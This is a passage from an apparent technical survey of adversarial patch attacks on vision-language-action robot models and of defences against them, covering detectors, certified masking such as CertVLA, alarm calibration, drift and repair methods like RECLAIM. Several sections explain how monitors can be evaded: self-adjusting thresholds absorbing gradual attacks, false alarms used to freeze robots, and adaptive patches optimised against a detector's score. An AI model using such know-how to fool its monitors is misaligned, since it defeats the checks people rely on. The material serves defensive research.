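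RND also reacted late, on average about 14 predictions after the patch appeared. A detector that monitors movement has to wait until the robot moves unusually, which may be too late to prevent a collision. VPC can raise an alarm on the first frame with a patch.

These results may not apply to optimised patches, which may make the robot move differently. Still, an operator whose robot repeats a few known tasks could easily add a movement detector, and a patch could affect the detector's input only by changing how the robot moves.

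### Comparing frames and cameras

A patch may work in some frames but not in others as the camera's view of it changes. A detector could look for this inconsistency, but an attacker can design a patch that works more consistently. *AdvSerial* (2026) attacked pedestrian detectors. A model that combines several frames filtered out earlier patches because their effects varied from frame to frame, but it did not filter out AdvSerial's pattern, whose effect stayed consistent across views. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) optimised a single printable texture that disrupted video models along camera paths not used in the optimisation, and confirmed the effect with real prints.

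The same is possible with robots. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimised the texture of a 3D object to keep working as a robot's wrist camera moves, and to draw the robot towards the object, which keeps it in view. Using more frames therefore helps mainly against patches not designed for a moving camera.

Comparing camera views may also fail to reveal a printed patch, because the patch is a real object and two cameras pointed at it will both show it. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector for self-driving cars that compares three overlapping cameras and two successive frames. They trained it to recognise blur, electromagnetic interference and faint digital noise that creates ghost objects. Unlike a printed patch, these attacks alter the images themselves, which can make the views disagree.

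A VLA could still choose different actions from each view, especially if only one camera can see the patch. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a flow-matching VLA to predict the same movement from two views of a scene. The training aims to make the robot less sensitive to camera position, not to detect attacks. But if it made the predictions agree closely on clean images, a large disagreement would be a clearer warning. Comparing views would require an extra run of the model for each view, and a patch visible to every camera might shift all the predictions in the same direction.

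Repeating patterns can also mislead stereo cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop their attack, and propose using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false depths.

Two models can also check each other on the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested this with a printed stop sign, optimised to make an object detector miss it. A test vehicle with a front camera drove towards the sign from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign, but a segmentation model, which outlines each object, still found it, and the disagreement revealed the attack. A robot could run a separate object finder alongside its VLA, which might help with the attacks on object perception that VPC can miss. But the stop sign was an easy case because its pattern targeted only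 one of the two models.

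## Proving that no small patch can change the action

The detectors described so far have been tested against particular patches, and they may perform differently against a new one. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every patch up to a given size, whatever its pixels. For patches, these proofs rely on masking part of the image, for instance with a grey square. If the mask covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect the model's prediction. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries masks all over the image and compares the predictions.

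### How large the masks have to be

Let $P$ be the side of the largest patch, $M$ the side of a mask and $s$ the stride, the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks, all in pixels. Along one axis, the masks start at 0, $s$, $2s$ and so on, with a final mask against the far edge. For any patch, consider the last mask that starts at or before the patch's first pixel. It starts at most $s-1$ pixels earlier, so it reaches the patch's far side if $M$ is at least $P+s-1$. The set therefore covers every patch with

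$$P\le M-s+1$$

The same reasoning applies to the other axis. The table gives the smallest masks for an image 224 pixels wide, with 64 masks in an 8 by 8 grid.

| Largest patch (pixels) | Share of the image (%) | Stride | Mask (pixels) | Hidden by one mask (%) | Hidden by two masks, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2.9 | 24 | 61 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 22 | 71 | 10.0 | 20.1 |
| 71 | 10.0 | 20 | 90 | 16.1 | 32.3 |

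More masks allow a shorter stride and smaller masks, but each mask requires another run of the model.

### Certificates for image classifiers

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) used masks to detect patches in small images. For a 5-by-5 patch on a 28-by-28 image, a 7-by-7 mask was moved one pixel at a time, giving 22 × 22 = 484 predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, there is a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring mask positions that each hide the patch completely. In the simplest version, a block counts as a vote for a label if all nine of its predictions agree, and votes for two different labels set off an alarm.

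If every block votes for "cat" on the clean image, at least one block will still vote for "cat" wherever the attacker puts the patch. If the patch makes another block vote for "truck", the alarm goes off; otherwise, the answer is still "cat". On CIFAR-10, a refined version labelled 92.4 per cent of clean images correctly and certified 43.8 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold raised the certified share to 77.6 per cent but reduced clean accuracy to 78.8 per cent.

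*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cuts the computation about a hundredfold by masking features instead of pixels, so that most of the network runs only once. Its network computes each feature from an area of 33 by 33 pixels, which limits how many features a patch can corrupt but also limits accuracy. At one setting, it certified 39 per cent of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, with a clean accuracy of only 60.9 per cent. The method does not suit OpenVLA, because a patch can affect every token from the first attention layer of its encoders onwards. A defender of OpenVLA therefore has to mask pixels and run the model again.

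Both methods can only raise an alarm. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a second round of masks to recover the correct label. If all the one-mask predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise it takes each prediction that differs from the majority, keeps its mask in place and adds every second mask in turn. It returns a minority label only if the label stays the same under every second mask. This should happen when the first mask hides the patch, because the second masks then cover only parts of a clean scene. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change.

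If the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the image is certified, meaning that no patch within the size limit can change the answer. Against patches covering 2 per cent of the image, 62.1 per cent of ImageNet images met this condition, and clean accuracy was 83.9 per cent, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended model. The certified share fell to 46.1 per cent for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5 per cent for patches 112 pixels wide. Processing an image with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3 per cent of images.

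The later *CertMask*, by Lyu, Lin and colleagues, needs only one round of masks, so the number of model runs grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one image several labels.

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to labelled clean images that the defender checks in advance. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that the same check cannot certify an image that already contains a successful patch. The check requires every two-mask prediction to match the prediction for the unmasked image, but masking the patch restores the original label, which differs from the attacked prediction. The paper's method combines up to four masks at once and certified 35.1 per cent of attacked ImageNet images, with patches only 16 pixels wide, about 0.5 per cent of the image at the usual resolution.

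### Why a robot needs more

A certificate for actions needs a tolerance because two actions, unlike two labels, are almost never exactly equal. Even without an attack, masking an empty corner of the table may change a VLA's action slightly, and masking the bowl may change it a lot, so the tolerance has to depend on what the masks hide. The robot also works in a closed loop, so a proof about one image does not cover the images the robot will see after it moves.

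*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It assumes the attacker controls one connected region that fits inside a $P$-by-$P$ square in each camera view. The attacker can set the region's pixels to any values and move the region between queries of the model.

CertVLA calls the action predicted with mask $i$ the anchor, $A_i$. It then adds each mask $j$ and compares the new prediction $A_{i,j}$ with the anchor:

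$$d(A_{i,j},A_i)=\frac{1}{hD}\sum_{r=1}^{h}\sum_{u=1}^{D}\frac{|A_{i,j,r,u}-A_{i,r,u}|}{\eta_u(A_{i,r,u})}$$

The robot carries out $h$ actions, each made up of $D$ numbers, before it queries the model again. The divisor $\eta_u$ is the distance from the anchor's value to the farther end of the allowed range, much as in the NAD measure of Wang and colleagues.

From clean episodes, CertVLA learns how large this distance normally is for each pair of masks. It takes the 95th percentile, $Q_{i,j}$, and divides by it:

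$$z_{i,j}=\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CertVLA accepts an anchor only if $z_{i,j}$ is at most a threshold $\tau$ for every second mask. The robot then carries out the anchor action, which the model predicted with a single mask in place.

Suppose there are three masks and one number to predict, between −1 and 1. The correct value is about 0.20, the patch changes the prediction to about −0.60, and only mask 2 hides the patch. Let $Q$ be 0.02 for each pair of different masks and $\tau$ be 1.5.

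| First mask | Alone | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 | Largest $z$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.22 | −0.59 | 25.6 | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.25 | Accepted |
| 3 | −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.17 | −0.58 | 23.7 | Rejected |

The largest difference for mask 1 is 0.82. Dividing this by 1.6, the distance from −0.60 to 1, gives 0.51, which is 25.6 times the normal value.

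The guarantee follows from the covering rule, which ensures that some second mask hides the patch. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same masks, so the attacker cannot influence the model's prediction for it. CertVLA has checked that the anchor lies within the tolerance of that prediction. However, the prediction may be a poor action even without an attack if the two masks hide the bowl.

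### From one query to a whole attempt

To choose $\tau$, CertVLA runs a separate set of clean episodes and gives each one a score:

$$S_e=\max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\, z_{e,q,i,j}$$

For each query $q$, CertVLA finds the anchor whose worst disagreement is smallest and records that disagreement. An episode's score is the largest value recorded across its queries. CertVLA sorts the scores of the $n$ calibration episodes and sets $\tau$ to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If new clean episodes resemble the calibration episodes, each has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of passing at every query.

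The main results use $\alpha=0.5$. With 99 calibration episodes, this makes $\tau$ the 50th smallest score, and the guarantee allows half of all clean attempts to fail the check at least once. That would be a very high false positive rate for an alarm. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 would raise $\tau$ to the 95th smallest score, which would reduce false alarms but also certify actions that a patch could move farther.

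An episode gets a certificate only if every query passes. The certificate proves that each action was within the tolerance of an action predicted without the patch. To prove that the task also succeeded, Lu, Peng and colleagues need to assume that every attempt whose actions all stay within the tolerance completes the task. They call this assumption dual-mask rollout correctness.

This is a demanding assumption. In the tests of Guo and colleagues, a constant offset of 0.03 on every number made OpenVLA fail most attempts. In the example above, the tolerance around 0.20 is 1.5 × 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.036, so that offset would pass at every query. The example's numbers are invented, but they show how a robot could fail with a valid certificate. Trying every pair of masks is enough to check PatchCleanser's condition for a clean image. The condition for a robot covers every path it could take within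 the tolerance, and no finite set of trials can confirm that.

### What CertVLA achieved

In the table, "defended" is the success rate under attack with CertVLA running, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" counts only the successes in which every query passed. The patches came from the attacks of Wang and colleagues and from UPA-RFAS. The study also tested the textured objects of Chen and colleagues.

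| Model | Patches, defended (%) | Patches, certified (%) | Textures, defended (%) | Textures, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.75 |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.5 | 61.75 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.75 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The defended rates are high. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 97 per cent of clean attempts in other studies, so CertVLA seems to remove most of the harm. The first row is harder to judge because the table has no clean result for the retrained OpenVLA. Ordinary OpenVLA succeeds in only about 68 to 77 per cent of clean attempts, depending on the study, but the extra training has presumably improved it. $\pi_0$ had the widest gap between the two rates on the Spatial suite, where it succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts against patches but had a certificate in only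 36 per cent.

"Certified" is also a weaker claim here than it is for PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent on ImageNet is a lower bound on its accuracy against any patch within the size limit. The 94 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT is the share of attempts that succeeded and passed the check with the patches tested. A different patch could make more queries fail the check, which would lower the certified rate.

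The 94 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the calibration. Unless many episodes have the same score, almost exactly half of new clean episodes should pass at $\alpha=0.5$, not just at least half. An attack should not make the check easier to pass, yet OpenVLA-OFT passed in at least 94 per cent of attacked episodes. The calibration episodes may have varied more than the test episodes, which could explain this but would also mean that the guaranteed pass rate for clean episodes does not strictly apply to the test.

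Lu, Peng and colleagues tried a pick-and-place task ten times per condition on a real Piper arm running $\pi_{0.5}$. The robot succeeded in 90 per cent of clean trials, 40 per cent with a patch, and 60 per cent with a patch and CertVLA. It had a certificate in 30 per cent. The defence gained two successes in ten trials. If it had no effect, a gain at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

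### Patches outside the limit

The proof depends on $P$, but the main text of *CertVLA* does not state which $P$ the main results use. Lu and colleagues made their UPA-RFAS patches 50 pixels wide on images of 224 pixels, and Wang and colleagues also used patches covering about 5 per cent of the image. One of CertVLA's sensitivity tests sets $P$ to 38. If the main results did too, these patches were too large for the guarantee, and the theorem would not support the figures in the certified column. Other tests use masks of 75 pixels or an 8 by 8 grid, and those two settings together would cover patches up to 54 pixels wide, which is enough for these attacks.

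Attackers can also use larger patches. When Lu and colleagues made patches from real images and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT, the model's success rate was 79.75 per cent with patches of 3 per cent, 61.5 per cent with 5 per cent and 20.75 per cent with 10 per cent. Rotating a patch can also take it over the limit, because the covering squares are upright. A 50-pixel patch turned by 45 degrees needs a square 71 pixels wide. A printed patch also takes up more of the wrist camera's view as the hand approaches it.

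In CertVLA's sensitivity tests, both the defended and the certified rates fell as the limit $P$ increased and mask size stayed fixed. They also fell when the masks became larger and their number stayed the same, more steeply for OpenVLA-OFT than for $\pi_0$.

If an attack exceeds the limit, CertVLA can issue a false certificate. Suppose an attacker puts identical prints in two corners of the scene, each of which can make the robot move the same wrong way on its own. If the first mask hides neither print, each second mask hides at most one, so at least one stays visible and controls the action. All the predictions then give the same wrong movement, and CertVLA accepts it.

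Xiang and colleagues showed how to cover two patches by treating every pair of masks as a single mask. On 500 ImageNet images, they certified 45.8 per cent against two patches that each took up 1 per cent of the image, compared with 63.2 per cent against one patch of 2 per cent. Sixty-four masks make 2,080 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and a two-round check would have to combine those pairs two at a time.

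Robots with two cameras have a similar problem, because the same printed patch usually appears in a different place in each view. If the two positions can vary independently, covering every pair of positions takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of masks. The main text does not explain how CertVLA combines masks across views.

### The number of model runs

Even for one patch in one view, CertVLA must run the model many times. It first runs the model once on the unmasked image. In the best case, it then accepts the first anchor after one run for the anchor and $K$ for the second masks, where $K$ is the number of masks, for a total of $K+2$ runs. In the worst case, it goes through every pair, which takes $K^2+K+1$ runs in total. With 64 masks, the total ranges from 66 to 4,161 runs.

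At OpenVLA's speed of about six runs per second, a query takes between 11 seconds and nearly 12 minutes, depending largely on the position of the patch. If only mask 32 hides the patch, CertVLA has to reject 31 anchors first, each after trying 32 different second masks. The total is 1 + 31 × 33 + 65 = 1,089 runs, or about three minutes for one action.

Several changes could shorten the check. Two masks with the same fill colour give the same image in either order, so a program that stored its results would need at most 2,081 runs. Running many masked images in parallel would also save time, and a model that outputs actions in chunks needs fewer queries per second of movement. But the main text of *CertVLA* reports no measured time per query, in simulation or on the real arm. A simulator can pause while the check runs, so the high success rates on LIBERO do not show that a robot could run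 the check while it works.

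## From a score per frame to an alarm and a response

Most of the detectors described so far give each frame a score. The operator still has to decide which scores should raise an alarm and how the robot should respond to one. Both decisions depend on how rare attacks are. When attacks are rare, almost all the alarms in a workplace can be false, even if the detector looked accurate in a test.

### How many alarms are real

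The probe that Horiba and colleagues built for $\pi_{0.5}$ had a false positive rate of 0.71 per cent and a recall of about 85 per cent when the patch appeared ten times per attempt. On a robot that makes five decisions a second, or 18,000 an hour, the probe would raise about 128 false alarms an hour with no attacker present.

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on the share $\pi$ of frames that contain a patch:

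$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. If one frame in 10,000 contains a patch, the operator can expect 0.85 real alarms and 71 false ones per 10,000 frames, so about 1.2 per cent of alarms are real. Horiba and colleagues report a precision of 96 per cent for the same probe, but nearly a fifth of the frames in their test must have contained a patch. For half of the alarms to be real, about one frame in 120 would have to contain a patch.

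In practice, attacked frames would come in clusters. A patch left on the table for an hour would set off about 15,000 alarms, compared with 128 in a normal hour. The number of alarms over a period is therefore much more informative than any single alarm.

### Waiting for several alarms

The robot could, for example, act only when three frames in a row raise an alarm. If frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be $0.0071^3$, and the robot would react to a false alarm about once every 155 hours. The rule delays the response, because the third alarm comes at least 0.4 seconds after the patch appears. It also lowers recall, because the chance that the first three attacked frames all raise an alarm is only 61 per cent. With ten attacked frames, the chance of getting three alarms in a row rises to 98 per cent.

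A single missed frame matters less if any three alarms out of five frames are enough. This rule would catch 97 per cent of patches within five frames, compared with 80 per cent for three alarms in a row, but it would raise a false alarm about once every 26 hours.

Even a short wait for more frames can be too long. In the attacked runs that Tae and Lee traced, the gripper closed after an average of four control steps. A model that outputs actions in chunks can carry out several control steps per decision, so the gripper could close before the detector has a second frame to check.

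Consecutive frames are also far from independent, which invalidates the calculation. If a shiny tin causes a false alarm, it will probably still be in view a fifth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next. The 128 false alarms per hour then form about 38 separate runs, of which 19 last three frames or more. The rule of three would still halve the interruptions, but the robot would respond to a false alarm about every three minutes instead of once in 155 hours. Misses cluster in the same way, since a patch that the detector cannot recognise in one frame usually looks much the same in the next.

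### Setting the threshold on clean data

An operator can avoid assumptions about single frames by setting the threshold on whole attempts. *SAFE*, the failure detector that reads a VLA's internal features, does this with functional conformal prediction. It records the scores throughout a set of successful attempts and computes the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment $t$. The threshold is

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+q_\alpha$$

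where the margin $q_\alpha$ is large enough that a chosen share of successful attempts, such as 90 per cent, never cross the line. A new successful attempt then has at most a 10 per cent chance of raising any alarm at all, however strongly its frames are correlated. By comparison, a false positive rate of 0.71 per cent on independent frames would interrupt 88 per cent of attempts that last 300 decisions.

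The guarantee holds only if the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the old ones, and it puts no limit on missed attacks. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, add a second guarantee, that at least a chosen share of failures will raise an alarm before the failure begins. Both guarantees held in every run for which their method found a suitable threshold. On tasks not used for calibration, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for other detectors. The second guarantee requires recordings of failures, each labelled with the moment it began, which an operator does not have for a patch that nobody has seen yet.

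Other results show that the false positive rate can far exceed its target. The gripper probe of Horiba and colleagues flagged 9.45 per cent of clean frames, against a target of at most 2 per cent. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a detector modelled on SAFE to flag 5 per cent of successful attempts, but it flagged 26.5 per cent on held-out tasks.

### Drift

Normal scores can also change from day to day. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) monitored a laboratory pipetting robot with a camera and scored each sample by how badly a simple model reconstructed images of the pipette tip. Normal samples averaged about 0.014 on one day and 0.028 on another, because the lighting and camera settings had changed. A fixed threshold of 0.02 would have been above the normal average on the first day but below it on the second.

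AEGIS recalibrates at the start of every run using the first six samples, on the assumption that they are normal. A robot that did this with a printed patch already on the table would learn to treat the patch as normal. Even with a new threshold for each plate, the detector caught only 23 of 36 faults in an offline test and flagged 6 of 10 normal samples. AEGIS therefore lets a high score pause the robot only if a vision-language model confirms the fault. The pause takes effect after about 13 seconds, which is acceptable for pipetting but far too slow for a moving arm.

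Calibration data can also include changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) added attempts with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its thresholds. On a real arm running $\pi_0$, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54 on average over nine settings. However, more than half of the test attempts failed, so a detector that flagged every attempt would have scored 0.73.

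A threshold can also adjust itself continuously. In *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026), the threshold $q_t$ moves after every frame:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the frame raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold moves. Each alarm raises the threshold and each frame without one lowers it slightly, which keeps the long-run alarm rate at $\alpha$ whether the scores change because of the weather or an attacker. If a patch raises every score by $\delta$ and stays in view, it causes only about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms. With $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.05$, that is 40 alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to $\alpha$ even though the patch is still there. An attacker who can raise the score gradually may never cause a noticeable burst of alarms. A rise of 0.0005 per frame would add only one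 alarm per 100 frames.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) limits this problem by updating the threshold only after successful attempts, so a patch that makes the robot fail cannot raise it. On one simulated suite, the detector flagged 94.1 per cent of failing attempts under this rule, compared with 29.4 per cent when the threshold was updated after every attempt. The false-alarm rate was 8 to 9 per cent in most tests but rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when several conditions changed together. The robot also needs a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded.

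### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose the robot resets the scene and starts again after every alarm. This saves time if the attempt was going to fail and wastes time if it was going to succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the false-alarm rate per successful attempt at which the two effects balance:

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C}$$

A share $p$ of attempts fail, and the detector raises an alarm in a share $d$ of those. The numerator contains the cost saved, where $c$ is the cost of one step, $T_f$ is the length of a failed attempt and $t_d$ is the step at which the alarm comes. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm, which consists of $\Delta$, the cost of a reset minus the cost of the steps it cuts short, and $C$, the cost of completing the task from the start.

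They treated a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. In one simulated test, OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7 per cent of attempts. A simple monitor, which counted the time since the robot's hand had last moved more than a centimetre, detected 88 per cent of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. With that detection performance, the monitor would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms in less than 1.0 per cent of successful attempts. It raised them in 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms in less than about 3 per cent of successful attempts.

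Failures caused by patches are presumably much rarer than that. If a patch caused one attempt in 1,000 to fail, then by the same formula a perfect detector could interrupt only about 0.02 per cent of clean attempts. But the formula counts only time. A collision with a person does far more harm than a reset, and including that harm would justify many more false alarms.

A less disruptive response also reduces the harm from false alarms. When the robot paused, pulled its hand back and then continued, instead of resetting, the added penalty from acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the two main tests. Continuing would probably help even less with a patch still in view, because the model would receive the same image again.

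### Stopping the robot

A robot that stops on every alarm gives an attacker an easy way to halt it. Horiba and colleagues' probe flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise. If printed noise has the same effect, an attacker with no knowledge of the model could use a sheet of it to stop a robot that relies on that probe. In their security survey, Liu and colleagues treat making a robot freeze as an attack in its own right, since a robot that is unavailable at a critical moment can be as harmful as one that moves wrongly.

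*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) exploited the same weakness with words. In simulation, false safety warnings made robots controlled by language models freeze, call a person for no reason or wait indefinitely. The paper warns that people who receive many false calls learn to ignore them, which would also help an attacker who uses a real patch.

Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm bolted to a table can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid falls over if it loses power, so its emergency stop has to run a controller that brings it to a stable stance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated such stops on a humanoid moving an object from a conveyor cart. About 28 per cent of stops triggered at regular intervals ended in a fall or a collision, mostly when the robot was picking up or putting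 down the object. The researchers trained a network to predict whether a stop would be safe at a given moment. On states recorded from the real robot, it flagged 94 per cent of the unsafe moments as unsafe, but also 30 per cent of the safe ones.

A robot holding a mug may need to set it down before stopping, which requires a free surface and a clear path. If the robot finds the surface with the same camera, the patch may misdirect that movement too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensing fault can cause both a safety check and its fallback to fail.

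### Slowing down, handing over and switching cameras

Slowing down keeps the task going while the detector gathers more evidence. At five decisions a second, a hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 8 cm between the first and third alarms. At 5 cm per second, it travels 2 cm and has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. But the arm still moves in the wrong direction, so slowing down only leaves more time for another response.

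In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot tries its fallbacks in a fixed order: brake safely, back up to its last acceptable state, find a new plan, and finally ask a person to take over by remote control. Backing up suits a patch attack well because the robot can retrace its recorded joint positions without the camera. A new plan based on the patched image may be no better than the old one. The paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

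A person can often recognise a strange print at a glance, but 128 false alarms an hour means one every 28 seconds. Handing over to a person is realistic only after a stricter rule has removed nearly all of the false alarms.

A robot with several cameras could ignore the one that shows the patch. This works only if another camera has a clear view and the model can do the task without the missing image. Horiba and colleagues made a one-camera version of $\pi_{0.5}$ by fine-tuning it with every wrist image blacked out. An operator who wants to switch cameras during a task would probably need to train the model for that in advance.

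### Repainting distractions

The robot can also keep working if a program removes the patch's influence. VPC does this by blocking attention to the suspicious squares, and Horiba and colleagues damp a feature inside the language model. A program can instead edit the image, which requires no access to the model's internals.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called BYOVLA. At the start of a task, the vision-language model GPT-4o lists everything in the image that is irrelevant to the instruction, and a segmentation model outlines each item. BYOVLA then blurs one object at a time, or adds noise to one part of the background, and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. It paints out an object if the change exceeds 2 mm, and recolours the background if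 the change for a background region exceeds 1 mm.

On a real arm, placing five irrelevant objects on the table lowered the success rate of Octo, a small VLA, from 67 to 27 per cent. BYOVLA fully restored it, but painting out every irrelevant object did not, probably because Octo had trained on cluttered scenes and the heavily edited image looked less familiar. For OpenVLA, the objects lowered success from 100 to 60 per cent, and BYOVLA regained 20 to 25 points. With 15 trials per condition, that gain is three or four extra successes, which could be due to chance.

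The objects were ordinary kitchen items, so these results do not show how BYOVLA would handle an adversarial patch. It seems well suited to a flat print next to the task, because the print is irrelevant to the instruction but influences the robot's movement. It would miss a pattern on the object the robot has to grasp, because that object is relevant. GPT-4o often missed some of the irrelevant items in OpenVLA's scene. Each intervention took about 2 seconds with Octo, and Hancock and colleagues tuned the thresholds by hand in their own test kitchen.

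### RECLAIM, a repair guided by the policy

RECLAIM, which Zhu and colleagues designed for patches, replaces the outside models with the VLA's own responses. It edits regions that receive steady attention that the presence of the robot's arm does not account for. It scores steadiness by dividing each square's average attention by its standard deviation over time, then lowers the score by up to 63 per cent where the joint angles place the arm.

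The score for each of its nine kinds of edit is

$$J=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m$ are the region's share of attention before and after the edit, $\Delta H$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is a constant set using normal images. If an edit cuts a region's share from 30 to 3 per cent, the first term is 0.9. The second term can add or subtract at most 0.3.

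This score alone would reward hiding the bowl, since that also reduces the attention it attracts. RECLAIM therefore accepts an edit only if a different kind of edit to the same region produces similar attention over the rest of the scene. It keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps, unless the arm moves into the region or the model stops producing valid actions. It also stores up to three regions for 120 steps and retests their edits alongside new ones at the next search.

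Zhu and colleagues compared RECLAIM with PAD and with APEX, another pixel-based defence, which looks for unusual blur and edges and paints over the region where it finds them. They tested APEX on only two suites. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates under UADA, with 60 simulated attempts per suite.

| Defence | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) | Mean time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
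| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 265 |
| PAD | 26.7 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 2,420 |
| APEX | – | 41.7 | 53.3 | – | 6,264 |
| RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 549 |

RECLAIM's average lead of 12 points over PAD is more than chance would usually produce, although the 8-point leads on Object and Goal could be chance. Its speed advantage is clearer. PAD's time already reflects a faster version of one part of its method, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that PAD would otherwise need 10.6 seconds per step. But RECLAIM's time per step is an average. Each of its searches takes 5.85 seconds, while the 19 steps between searches take only about 5 seconds in total, so a real arm would spend more than half of its time waiting.

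Zhu and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of RECLAIM. Overlap is the area that the edit and the patch share, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

| Version | Success under UADA (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RECLAIM | 52.9 | 50.8 |
| Filling in from the surroundings as the only edit | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| One grey fill as the only edit | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| Grey fill over all suspicious regions, without scoring | 7.1 | 14.9 |
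| No memory | 4.2 | 16.9 |

Testing each region before editing it is clearly essential, but having nine edits to choose from may not be, because the 5-point gain over always filling in the region from its surroundings is within the sampling error.

The test in the last row changed several things together, so it doesn't establish that memory matters most. Without memory, RECLAIM searched at every step, so it had no stored regions and no longer kept each edit for 20 steps. The edit could then change or vanish from one step to the next, and the patch could take control whenever it was uncovered. Searching at every step probably also shortened the period over which RECLAIM checked whether attention was steady, from roughly 100 steps to 5. The result shows that constant searching works badly, but not how much the stored regions contribute. The patches also stayed at fixed positions in the image,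 which favours a method that remembers positions. In a wrist camera's view, a remembered region would soon be in the wrong place.

RECLAIM has no separate alarm, so it can also edit images that contain no attack. Over the four suites, the success rate on clean images fell only to 67.5 per cent, but on the Long suite it fell by 20 points on clean images and by 25 with harmless patches. Across all four suites, the edits overlapped the harmless patches by less than 2 per cent on average, so the damage must have come mostly from edits elsewhere in the scene.

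Whether RECLAIM is worth running therefore depends on how common attacks are. On the measured averages, it raises overall success only if more than about one attempt in 43 is under attack, or about one in three on the Long suite. These estimates rest on few clean attempts, but attacks are almost certainly rarer than either figure on most robots. VPC on OpenVLA and Horiba and colleagues' probe on $\pi_{0.5}$ left clean success essentially unchanged because they intervene only after an alarm. Running RECLAIM only after a detector raises an alarm might likewise avoid much of the loss in clean success.

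## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Almost all the detection rates reported so far come from patches designed only to make the model err. An attacker who has read about the detector can optimise a new patch both to make the model err and to avoid whatever the detector measures.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, and many different patterns can make a robot fail, but an optimiser returns just one of them. If a detector recognises that pattern, another may do as much harm and score much lower on the detector. The probe that Horiba and colleagues trained, for example, responded strongly to noisy patches but hardly at all to plain ones. Defences can also fail as soon as the attack changes, as did the encoder that Xu and colleagues retrained to ignore patches.

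### The adaptive objective

The usual adaptive attack adds the detector's score to the attacker's loss:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(p)+\lambda\,S(p)$$

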